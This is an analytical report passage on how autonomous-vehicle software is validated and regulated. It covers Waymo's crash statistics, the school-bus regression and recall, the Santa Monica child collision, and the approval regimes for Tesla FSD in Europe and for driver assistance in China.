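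In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, says that Waymo can patch its fleet and "it shouldn't repeat the same error twice". Many people expect this of machine learning. Since no two construction sites look quite the same, a patch for an error at one has to work at the next as well.

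### Why one version can't prove itself on deaths

Deaths are so rare that even a large fleet takes years to measure them. American drivers have had about 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). Take a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. As with the validation targets under SOTIF, the distance *d* that a fleet must drive without a death is 3.0 divided by the rate per mile:

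d = 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

Driving this far without a death shows, with 95 percent confidence, that a fleet's fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. If one person dies, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

In 2025 Waymo drove about two million miles a week, so a version replaced after 11 weeks would have driven at most 22 million miles. The fleet has since grown. It had passed 220 million miles by the end of March (Waymo 2026) and drove roughly 51 million in the next three months, or about four million a week. At that pace, a version would cover about 44 million miles in 11 weeks. Even with no deaths, 44 million miles would rule out only a rate above 6.8 deaths per 100 million miles, six times the human rate. Waymo would have to keep the same software for 16 months to reach 275 million miles.

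Waymo's whole record is now close to the 275 million miles, but it combines many versions. The company does not report deaths separately and says it has not yet driven enough for a statistically significant result. IIHS data make this easy to believe. Human drivers on comparable streets would be involved in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles, a count so small that one or two crashes could change the conclusion. (The institute counts every vehicle in a fatal crash, which is one reason its rate is about twice as high as the national one.)

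Waymo can assess a version sooner by counting less severe crashes. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles. About 14 million miles without one would therefore show that a version is no worse than human drivers, and Waymo covers that distance in less than a month.

It is much harder to tell whether a version is worse than the one before. Waymo's cars have had three serious-injury crashes in 271 million miles, or about 0.5 every 11 weeks. If a new version doubled the risk, the expected number over the same period would be one. Nobody could distinguish the two rates from 11 weeks of crash data, and by then the next version would be on the road.

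### Carrying evidence from one version to the next

Waymo has to use evidence from old versions to judge new ones. Favarò and colleagues allow data from earlier releases if those releases are still "behaviorally relevant", and the weight the data deserve depends on how much has changed. After a small correction to how the car handles roundabouts, most of the old data remain informative if tests confirm that the rest of its driving has not changed. A new set of sensors requires extra reviews.

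Waymo can use the miles driven by an old version to test a new one by running the new version through the same situations in simulation and comparing the two. This works as long as the simulation is accurate and other road users would have behaved in much the same way. Waymo then checks the simulation's predictions on real roads by releasing the new version to a few cars first.

The third part is the record of the approval process. If a company has approved many versions and the crash rate has stayed low throughout, that is evidence about how it chooses versions, and the next one comes from the same process. Waymo's record supports this inference. Its reduction in injury crashes was 80 percent after 7.1 million miles and 82 percent after 271 million, although the software and the service area changed a great deal over those years. The inference is reasonable, but it depends on the approval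 process staying the same, and a company under pressure to expand could weaken that process long before the crash statistics changed.

The pooled figures would be slow to show such a change. If the rate of injury crashes had doubled in the second quarter of 2026, from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles, the total reduction would have fallen only from 82 to 79 percent. Waymo defends pooling by arguing that smaller samples have wider margins of error and noting that researchers pool emergency braking systems from different manufacturers. Pooling suits Waymo's aim of measuring whether its service has made roads safer so far. The company itself points to its release process as the way to judge whether the latest version is safe.

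Past mileage is also weaker evidence of safety when the car operates in new conditions. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* examines how much weight an insurer should give past mileage after such a change. If each mile on city streets counted as a tenth of a freeway mile, a ratio invented here for illustration, Waymo's 271 million miles would count as about 27 million freeway miles. Those miles may have provided almost no evidence of how the car would handle construction closures on freeways.

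### A child near a school

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account. Five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, went round its front and crossed quickly between it and a large SUV. The Waymo was going 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone, about 12 metres past the end of a stretch with a 15 mph limit. It braked but hit her with its front right corner. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

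Waymo said its car had slowed to under 6 mph before the impact. According to the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The Robot Report noted at the time that this was hard to verify because Waymo had released no video. The NTSB has since obtained video from the school and the car, but its preliminary account gives no impact speed.

The claim is physically plausible. A car braking at 8 metres per second squared needs about 3.2 metres to slow from 17 to 6 mph, and 1.2 metres to slow from 17 to 14. The modelled driver would therefore have started braking two metres closer to the girl. A car at 17 mph covers two metres in about a quarter of a second, and a computer can easily react that much sooner than a person.

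But the human driver in the model is in the same place and going at the same speed as the robotaxi, and a careful driver might have been going more slowly. At 10 mph, a car can brake to a stop in about 1.3 metres, and it covers less ground while the driver reacts. A driver at that speed, with the same reaction time as Waymo's modelled human, would have stopped before reaching her. So the robotaxi may well have reacted better than a person would, but driven faster than a cautious person would have.

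A cautious driver might have slowed to 10 mph, depending on what was visible. NHTSA recorded that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby during school drop-off hours, and it is asking whether the car was cautious enough. The car was driving well below the limit, and Riggs told KQED that many human drivers exceed the limit in school zones, so an average driver might have hit her harder. But Waymo's claim was about a fully attentive driver, who would also have noticed the school.

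The same gap exists in Waymo's release criteria. Its collision avoidance tests begin with a conflict that somebody else has started, so they measure the car's response but not its choice of speed beforehand. Other criteria, such as those for behaviour near pedestrians, could cover that choice, but Waymo has not published what it requires of a car passing a school.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 28 January, and Waymo has answered its request for information. The agency's eight-month target passed in September, but the evaluation still appears to be open as of December 2026. The NTSB's investigation also appears to be open, with no finding yet on probable cause.

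## Waymo and school buses: an update, a fix, and incidents after the fix

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm, a folding stop sign on the driver's side. Other drivers must wait until the lights are off and the arm is back in. In autumn 2025, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly slowed or stopped for these buses, then drove past too early. Waymo traced this regression to a single software release and gave NHTSA a dated timeline of its steps from that release to the fix.

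### Two features that worked separately

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes the two parts of the driving software involved. One is an older feature that keeps the robotaxi from holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. For example, the robotaxi should move if it is blocking a city bus that is trying to pull out. The other part predicts what other road users intend to do, and Waymo changed the prediction method in the release of 20 August 2025.

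After that change, a robotaxi could stop for a school bus with its stop arm out, then pass the bus while children might still be crossing. While the robotaxi waited, its software predicted what nearby vehicles would do next and sometimes inferred that the robotaxi was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The older feature then moved the robotaxi out of the way, which took it past the bus.

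A better prediction method could cause this, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the older feature moves the car whenever the estimated chance that the car is blocking a priority vehicle exceeds 70 percent. With the old prediction method, the estimate near a stopped school bus never exceeds 60 percent, so the car stays where it is. The new method is more accurate on average, but in a few of these encounters it estimates 75 percent, and the car drives on. A team that tested the new method by itself would see the improved accuracy but not this failure.

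The older feature was arguably flawed because it had no exception for stopped school buses. According to Waymo, earlier software had included the feature without behaving like this, so ordinary driving had not revealed the missing exception. A test that checked only whether the car stopped for the bus could also have missed the regression, because the car often stopped at first. Waymo does not explain in its filing why its tests missed it.

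After the fix, the software prioritises staying stopped for a school bus with flashing lights or an extended stop arm over getting out of another vehicle's way. This is a sensible fix because it works even when the prediction is wrong, but the software still has to recognise a school bus with its signals on.

Waymo's driving system passed 100 million miles in July 2025, a month before the release, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that if the failures were new, the earlier miles were driven on different software and did not predict how safely the cars would behave around school buses.

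### Eight weeks to repair the fleet

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo issues the release with the new prediction method |
| Mid-September | Waymo installs it widely across the fleet |
| 22 September | First known event: a robotaxi slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on |
| October | Engineers look into a rise in such events, find the cause and write a fix |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation, PE25013 |
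| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to send out the fix as a hotfix, without waiting for the next regular release |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the hotfix in stages |
| 20 November | The Austin school district reports 19 violations and demands that Waymo stop driving at school hours |
| 24 November | NHTSA asks whether Waymo will file a recall |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides to recall 3,067 vehicles |
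| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report |

Waymo decided on the hotfix 38 days after the first known event and had it on every car after 56 days. This was fast compared with Tesla's Autopilot recall, which came 28 months after NHTSA began investigating, though Waymo had a narrower fault to fix and owned all the cars. At two million miles a week, the fleet still drove about 16 million miles in those eight weeks, most of them without the fix.

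Waymo found the first event through its own monitoring. NHTSA learned of the problem from a media report about a robotaxi in Atlanta, also on 22 September, and then opened its evaluation. The car came out of a side street to the right of a stopped bus and halted. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and continued down the other side past the stop arm. Waymo does not say whether this was the event it had found.

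The Atlanta case prompted the Austin school district in Texas to check its recordings, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. Austin's bus drivers had not reported any robotaxis. But according to Ekbatani's *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026), the district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch drivers who ignore the stop arm. Without those cameras, most of the Austin violations might never have become public.

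Waymo sent out the hotfix without declaring a defect. On 24 November, Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025) whether it had stopped driving during school hours, whether it had a fix, and whether it would file a recall for it. Waymo's Safety Board decided on the recall eight days later, after reviewing figures on how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The cars already had the new software, so the recall didn't change them, but it put the defect on the public record and made a later recall query possible.

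### The dispute over school hours

On 5 November, the day it began installing the hotfix, Waymo wrote to the Austin district that software updates were in place. The district's lawyers replied in Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) that robotaxis had illegally passed its buses 19 times since the start of the school year, or 1.5 times a week. Five of those came after Waymo's letter. In one, a robotaxi drove past a stopped bus moments after a student crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stay off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

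NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* dates the latest of these five violations to 14 November, three days before Waymo finished installing the update. The cars may still have been running the old software, so the violations did not prove that the fix had failed. An incident on 1 December was better evidence, because every car had the fix by then. A Waymo passed a bus as students were boarding, after the bus had been standing with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, the district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, said in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*.

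Waymo refused to stop, and Sneed said the company "did not agree with our risk assessment", as quoted in WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025). At first Waymo gave the public no further reason and did not answer when asked for one, according to a Reuters report in the AI Incident Database. When it announced the recall on 5 December, Waymo said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. It also cited its low rate of crashes that injure pedestrians. In the recall filing, Waymo added that no collisions had occurred and that the cars could still use their sensors to detect and avoid people while passing a bus.

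The argument about sensors is only partly convincing. A robotaxi that passes a bus while scanning in every direction is probably less dangerous than a driver who hasn't noticed the bus. But a child walking around the front of a bus may be hidden from both sensors and people until the last moment, which is a good reason to make everyone wait.

A rough calculation can test Waymo's comparison with human drivers. Ekbatani reports that Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, or about 194 a week over a 36-week school year. At 1.5 a week, Waymo accounted for about one in 130 of them. Waymo would have matched the average driver only if its cars had made up about one in 130 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. That share seems too high for a company with about 3,000 cars nationwide, even though robotaxis drive more each day than private cars.

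Koopman's rough estimate is that Waymo's record was perhaps ten times worse than human drivers'. Most of the violations behind such estimates happened before the fix, while Waymo was describing its performance afterwards, so they could both be right. NHTSA asked for the number of times each car had met a stopped school bus, which would settle the matter.

The district's demand would have kept Waymo off the road for more than eight hours on every school day, including both rush hours. Many passengers would presumably have ridden with human drivers instead, who also pass school buses and who injure pedestrians more often than Waymo's cars do. Instead of stopping service during those hours, Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking apps to route the cars away from the buses, as Koopman suggests.

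In Austin, Waymo relied on the software fix alone and kept driving at school hours after the violation of 1 December 2025. By contrast, when its cars drove into construction zones in 2026, its Field Safety Committee limited freeway driving until engineers could find and address the causes, according to a recall report by Waymo (2026).

The fines gave Waymo little reason to reconsider. By March 2026 the district had issued 25 tickets, and Waymo had paid them all on time, a district police official told The Texas Tribune (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) puts the fine at $300 per ticket, which would make the total $7,500. Koopman notes that a human driver with dozens of such violations would probably have lost their licence. He proposes a points system that would force a company to suspend driving after repeated dangerous violations,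 and asks whether people outside the company should have a say in that decision.

### A remote worker answers "No"

In early December the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two robotaxis and tested them for four hours. According to the district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, two or three more violations followed. A car park is a good place to check whether the software recognises different buses and their signals, but the recalled fault is hard to reproduce there because it depended on the software's predictions about other traffic.

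By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one of them, which happened in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January. A school bus had stopped to pick up students on a road with two lanes in each direction and no barrier between the two directions. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

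The Waymo sent the company's remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus. Then a worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still extended. The car behind the Waymo followed. Nobody was hurt.

Five human drivers broke the same law at the same bus, so the robotaxi did no worse than they did. Four had already passed the bus when the worker replied, which may have made it look as though traffic could go. The NTSB has not said what the worker could see, how long they had to answer, or whether the car would have driven on without an answer.

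The robotaxi acted correctly until it received the remote worker's answer. It had stopped and contacted remote staff, while Koopman had criticized Cruise's car for moving off without contacting its own. The recall fix may have worked as designed, because it keeps the car stopped for a school bus with its signals on, and the worker had said that this was not one.

A human backup therefore adds safety only if people make fewer mistakes than the software on the cases they receive, which are the hardest ones for the software. Suppose, with invented numbers, that workers get this question 1,000 times a month when a bus has its signals on, and they answer correctly 99 percent of the time. Ten cars a month would then drive past a stopped bus. If two workers had to agree before a car could go, and their mistakes were independent, the number would fall to one every ten months. But both workers would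 be looking at the same pictures, so one bad camera angle could mislead them both.

The two possible mistakes also differ greatly in severity. A passenger loses a little time if a worker wrongly says that the signals are on, but a child may be hit if the worker wrongly says that they are off. Waymo could accept a "yes" from one worker at once and require further confirmation for a "no", though this would leave more robotaxis stuck near parked buses.

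NHTSA had asked about this part of the system six weeks before the incident. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, the agency asked when a remote worker may let a car pass a stopped bus and how Waymo designs the screens its workers use. It also asked for video of all remote assistance during the incidents.

The NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January, according to Education Week (2026). Its preliminary account, published on 3 March, reported the worker's wrong answer but did not name a probable cause. A headline in the trade magazine School Bus Fleet, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), went further than that account. The board has published no finding on the cause since then, and the investigation still appears to be open in December 2026. Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean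 2027 or early 2028.

### The recall query

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, and closed PE25013 after more than a year. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that the query covers nearly three quarters of the vehicles Waymo owns. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when every affected car had the fix. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the agency will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

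So the fix did not end the problem, but it may have reduced it. Installation ended eight weeks after the first known event and almost a year before NHTSA opened the query. Suppose NHTSA had counted 100 incidents, 45 in those eight weeks and 55 in the 50 weeks that followed. Most would have come after the fix, but the rate would have fallen from 5.6 a week to 1.1. Outsiders cannot do this calculation with the real figures because NHTSA keeps the total confidential.

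Waymo replied that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March, Bot Mutiny reports. If that is correct, it is strong evidence of progress in Austin, where every bus has cameras. At the earlier rate of 1.5 violations a week, Waymo would have had about 30 in the roughly 20 school weeks between April and early November. The evidence is weaker for Atlanta, where, according to Koopman, reports depend on someone seeing the violation. Waymo also did not say which changes made the difference. If later updates solved the problem, the November 2025 remedy may still have been inadequate.

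Before the query opened, Koopman counted two failed fixes and asked why anyone should believe a company that says a problem is fixed. He may have counted one fix twice, because Waymo's filing describes only one update. The district seems to have done the same when it complained about a November update and a December recall. But Koopman's question is fair, because Waymo expressed confidence in the update on 5 December, four days after a car running it passed a bus in Austin.

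Some evidence suggests that the recalled fault was never the only cause. Waymo linked it to 12 citations from between 25 September and 14 November, but the district had counted 19 violations by then. The district's count began in the first week of classes in August, several weeks before most cars had the new release. Hafezizadeh said some robotaxis had approached the buses without stopping at all, which suggests their software may not have recognised the signals.

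The later incidents may have happened because the new priority rule failed in some situations, the software missed the lights or the stop arm, remote workers gave more wrong answers, or a later release introduced a new regression. NHTSA and Waymo have not published a breakdown of the incidents by cause. The only incident described in detail, on 12 January, involved a wrong answer from a remote worker.

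The recall covers only software released before 5 November 2025, so it does not apply to the versions running when Waymo vehicles passed buses in December and January. If NHTSA finds the remedy inadequate, it can press Waymo for a new or wider recall. The agency aims to complete the query within eight months, by July 2027.

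## Approving software before it reaches the road: United Nations rules, Europe and China

NHTSA investigated Tesla and Waymo when their software was already on the road, because manufacturers in the United States certify their own cars. In the European Union (EU), a manufacturer needs a government's approval before the first sale, under a system called type approval. A national authority examines the documents and a representative vehicle or part, and once it approves them, the manufacturer may sell any number of copies. An approval from one member state normally holds in all 27. The Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, issues about 50,000 approvals a year for vehicles and components, according to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*.

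Type approval assumes that vehicles and parts stay the same after they leave the factory. A headlamp does, but a wireless update to a parked car can change how it brakes, and the car then no longer matches the approved design.

Government delegates write many of the technical rules at a United Nations forum in Geneva, and countries that apply one of these UN regulations accept each other's approvals under it. UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, covers software updates. Zastrow (2021), presenting it for the carmaker Stellantis, said it was meant to ensure that a car's software "is and stays compliant with vehicle type approval". The EU has since added the regulation to its own approval requirements.

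### How Regulation 156 handles an update

The authority examines the manufacturer as well as the car. The manufacturer must show that it has a software update management system, meaning working procedures for preparing, checking, recording and delivering updates. If the authority is satisfied, it issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. *UN Regulation No. 156*, in Glama's copy, also requires the authority to test a vehicle to confirm that the manufacturer does what its documents describe. The authority may check again at any time and withdraw the certificate. Waymo's safety case also relies on a sound approval process to justify each new release, but under Regulation 156 someone outside the company audits the process.

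The regulation also ties software to approvals through an identifier, the RXSWIN, where X is the number of a UN regulation. Regulation 79 covers steering, so the identifier for approved steering software starts with RX79, followed by the manufacturer's own number, as UL Solutions' *Software update management systems according to UNECE R156* explains. An inspector can compare the identifier with the approval. The manufacturer must change the identifier when an update leads to an extended or new approval.

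Before each update, the manufacturer must work out whether the change affects an approval. *UN Regulation No 156* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021) lists three signs that it might: the documents filed with the authority need changing, the old test results no longer cover the modified vehicle, or a changed function affects the approval. If none of these applies, the manufacturer may send the update without asking the authority, but it must record its reasoning and confirm that the update passed its own tests. Otherwise the update goes to the authority, which decides whether to amend the approval or require a new one, and which tests to repeat.

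### A retrained network in the approval process

Suppose a carmaker retrains the network that recognises pedestrians, because the car has been braking late for people in dark winter coats.

| Step | What happens to the retrained network |
|---|---|
| Identify the version | The company records a version number and a checksum, a short code calculated from the file that reveals later tampering |
| Trace dependencies | Engineers find that automatic emergency braking, which has its own approval, uses the same network |
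| Check the filed documents | They describe camera-based pedestrian detection, which is still accurate |
| Check the test results | The company must judge whether the old results still cover the car |
| Check the functions | The car does nothing new, and its speed range stays the same |
| Decide | The company either records why no approval is affected or applies to the authority and waits |
| Install | The company tells owners what the update is for, and the car stays parked if installing it on the move would be unsafe |

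Most of these steps are as easy for a neural network as for ordinary code, but it is harder to decide whether earlier test results still apply. Retraining can change every weight in the network, so on a strict reading the old results never cover the new version, and every retraining has to go to the authority. On a lenient reading, they still cover it if the car passes the same tests again. But approval tests stage a limited number of scenes, often with standard dummies, so a network that has become much worse at recognising people in wheelchairs could still pass. The manufacturer is the first to judge whether the old results apply, and the authority may discover a mistake only in an audit or after a crash.

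If an update needs no new approval, the old and new networks can carry the same software identifier (RXSWIN), so a crash investigator has to ask for the manufacturer's own version records to tell them apart. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026) describes a plan to add software identification to 13 regulations, including the one on driver assistance. Manufacturers would also have to tell the test laboratory which hardware and software influenced the test results.

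### Rules for driver assistance and for driverless cars

UN Regulation 171 covers "driver control assistance systems", which are Level 2 systems. It contains more than 400 requirements, according to The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla's FSD Supervised* (2026). Manufacturers must submit a safety analysis for audit and take measures to keep drivers from relying too much on the system. After approval, they must report safety-critical incidents and describe the system's performance at least once a year, according to Electrek's *Tesla gets FSD Supervised approved in the Netherlands*. These reports go to the authority, whereas NHTSA publishes much of what it receives under the Standing General Order.

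On 24 June 2026 the UN forum adopted the first worldwide rules for automated driving systems, based on a safety case and a safety management system (Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026)). One version, UN Regulation 185, is for countries that use the UN's type-approval system. The other, a "global technical regulation", is for a wider group that includes the United States and China.

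The global version, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires a manufacturer to test its system in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and to show in a safety case that the system can handle the entire driving task. The manufacturer must also monitor its vehicles and report on them after release. Safety cases were already part of the UL 4600 standard in 2020, but nobody had to approve them. Under Regulation 185, a government can read the safety case and refuse approval.

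The regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026. Member countries have six months to object after the UN notifies them of a new regulation. This one was adopted on 24 June, so the period cannot end before 24 December. The global technical regulation has no effect in any country until that country writes it into its own law. The international motoring federation FIA welcomed both but called them "the beginning of an evolving regulatory framework" in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026).

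### Tesla's route into Europe

Tesla's FSD lets drivers take their hands off the wheel and starts manoeuvres on its own. It does not fully comply with Regulation 171, according to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*. In *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group in Brussels, said it thought FSD went beyond even the amendments then being prepared. Tesla therefore applied under Article 39 of the EU's approval law, an exception for technology that the common rules do not yet cover (heise's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands*). On 10 April 2026 the RDW granted a provisional approval, valid only in the Netherlands.

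The RDW had spent more than 18 months on the assessment. Its staff carried out over 1,000 test runs during more than 3,000 hours on test tracks and public roads, including in heavy city traffic and extreme weather. They also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven with FSD in Europe, comparing the test cars with recent Teslas without FSD. In June 2026, Reuters reported that Tesla had shown European regulators misleading safety data. After ETSC and others cited that report, the RDW stressed that its own experts had checked Tesla's figures and statistical methods.

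The RDW's comparison is fairer than Tesla's American one, which compares its cars with an average that includes much older cars. But the RDW has not published the crash rates, and Tesla asked for its safety file to stay sealed (Popa, 2026, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*). If trained testers drove the FSD cars, they probably watched the road more closely than customers do. The distance was also short, at 1.8 million kilometres. Even if nobody had been hurt, the RDW could be 95 percent confident only that injuries happened less than once every 600,000 kilometres.

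In its June explanation, the RDW wrote that nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas with FSD had since driven about 24 million kilometres "without any relevant incidents". It did not define "relevant". If it meant that nobody died, that distance is only enough to rule out a rate above one death per 8 million kilometres, while American drivers average about one per 148 million. The RDW's wording has also become more cautious. It called FSD "safer than other driver assistance systems" when it announced the approval, but "at least as safe as" them in June.

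The approval came with conditions. Sensors check that the driver's eyes are on the road and that their hands are free to take the wheel, and a driver who keeps looking away cannot use the system for a while. Tesla must report every month instead of every year. The RDW also pointed out that European cars run different software from American ones. So neither the crashes in NHTSA's files nor the billions of kilometres that Tesla cites can prove whether the European version is safe.

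### What the other countries wanted changed

Four days after the Dutch decision, a Tesla manager was lobbying Swedish officials to approve FSD, before regulators had reviewed any documents on it, according to emails described in ARY News' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show*. Sweden objected that the car could exceed speed limits. France shared that concern and wanted stricter driver monitoring. Germany called the name "Full Self-Driving" misleading.

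The complaint about speed was serious. Drivers could let the car exceed the speed limit by up to 50 percent, or 75 km/h on a street with a 50 km/h limit. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, a car needs about 27 metres to stop from 75 km/h, compared with 12 metres from 50 km/h.

Tesla gave way in the autumn, cutting the speed margin to 10 percent and making it return to zero whenever the car starts. Drivers must now hold the wheel above 130 km/h. Tesla also made the attention warnings come earlier and renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving. The RDW had to approve the new speed cap, and announced on 3 November that it had done so (Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). Prior (2026) reports that a Belgian group, Johanna.be, recorded speeds up to 50 percent over the limit in its own tests. That matches the old maximum, so the group's cars may not have had the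 new cap.

These countries had more influence than NHTSA had over Autopilot. NHTSA also objected to that name, but the 2023 recall left it in place. European governments could get a new name and a lower speed margin without proving a defect, because Tesla needed their votes.

By late November, 12 of the 27 EU states had accepted the Dutch approval, most recently Italy. A vote on EU-wide approval is due on 15 December 2026, and Tesla needs the support of at least 15 states with 65 percent of the EU's population. Germany's transport minister backs fast approval, according to Stan (2026), in *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*. France announced on 4 December that it would vote yes (Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026)). If Germany, France and the 12 states all vote in favour, Tesla will have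 14 countries with roughly 62 percent of the population, still one country and a few percentage points short. If the proposal fails, the existing national approvals lapse after six months, according to Jakobi, who also reports that the European Commission wanted further technical changes before any approval.

The vote also matters to other carmakers because, if Tesla wins, the Commission must propose changes to Regulation 171 that could extend Tesla's exception to all of them. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* criticises the committee for meeting behind closed doors, where road safety groups cannot question the evidence. That criticism is fair for such a significant decision, even if some of the evidence is commercially sensitive.

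### China after the Xiaomi crash

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province, and three university students died. By Xiaomi's account, the car was travelling at 116 km/h with its driver assistance on when it reached a lane closed for roadworks. It warned of an obstacle and began to slow down. The driver took over about a second later, but the car hit the barrier at about 97 km/h, two to four seconds after the warning. Even an attentive driver might have crashed, because a driver who took two seconds to react and then braked hard would have needed about 129 metres to stop from 116 km/h, and a car at that speed covers that distance in four seconds.

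Eighteen days later, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology called in nearly 60 industry representatives. It told carmakers to stop using customers as public beta testers of driver assistance, to send out fewer updates, and to test each one properly and get official approval before releasing it. It also told them not to advertise "smart" or "autonomous" driving. Chinese carmakers had been competing to add features quickly, so these instructions required them to change how they released software.

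Carmakers changed their language first. Xiaomi replaced "smart driving" with "assisted driving" in its sales material, and its competitors talked more about safety at the Shanghai motor show that April. In September 2025 Xiaomi recalled about 117,000 SU7s because their motorway assistance could fail to recognise or warn of hazards in unusual situations. It delivered the fix as a wireless update, as Tesla had done with Autopilot.

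In September 2025 the ministry began turning its instructions into lasting rules by asking for comments on a mandatory standard for Level 2 systems. *China Moves to Tighten Rules on L2 Driving Assistance* (Sagathevan, 2025) described the standard as the next step after the limits on marketing. The final version, GB 47955-2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It sets requirements for systems that keep to a single lane, systems that change lanes and systems that follow a navigation route. According to Caixin's *China Sets Safety Requirements for Assisted Driving* (2026), it also covers data recording, the manufacturer's safety arrangements and user training. The standard will affect most of the market, because 70 percent of new passenger cars in China now have Level 2 systems (Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles*).

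A separate mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles follows on 1 July 2027, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and 4*. China has moved quickly, publishing a Level 2 standard about 15 months after the Xiaomi crash. In the United States, NHTSA opened its Autopilot investigation in August 2021, and the resulting recall came 28 months later and covered only Tesla's cars. Tesla had also waited for regulators in China, and began sending its assisted driving software to some customers there on 4 December 2026.

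### Delayed fixes and fewer experiments

Prior approval can delay repairs as well as new features. Waymo had its school bus fix on every car 18 days after deciding to send it out. If it had also had to wait four weeks for an authority's permission, the fleet, at two million miles a week, would have driven another eight million miles with a known fault. The authority might not have caught the original fault either, since Waymo's own tests had missed it.

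An authority could let companies send urgent fixes at once and review them afterwards, at least when a fix only makes the car drive more cautiously. That would avoid much of the delay caused by requiring approval first, though cautious driving has risks too, as Tesla's phantom braking showed. New features are less urgent, because nobody is in danger while customers wait for them.

The main benefit of prior approval is that fewer untrained people test unfinished software in traffic. American customers began using the FSD beta in October 2020, five and a half years before the Dutch approval. The public data are not sufficient to show whether people crash more or less with FSD than they would without it, so we don't know whether the wait spared Europeans any injuries. ETSC wrote in a letter to ministers that independent research had found no safety benefit from this kind of assistance beyond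 the crash-avoidance technology that EU law already requires. That is a good reason to doubt Tesla's claims, but it does not show that FSD causes more injuries.

To measure the system's effect on injuries, researchers would need injuries per kilometre for the same car models, with and without the system, on similar roads. Comparing death rates in Europe and the United States would help little, because roads, speeds and drivers differ. A better comparison may soon be possible within Europe, because countries accepted the Dutch approval at different times. Researchers could compare Teslas in Italy before and after November 2026 with Teslas in countries that had not approved the system. They would need mileage and crash data from Tesla or the authorities, and the RDW has so far published only totals.

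Crashes also get less scrutiny in Europe. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) points out that Europe has no equivalent of the NTSB. The RDW probably knew more about FSD before its release than NHTSA did, but Europeans cannot read a detailed public investigation like the one that followed Uber's crash in Tempe.

### Safety cases in Congress

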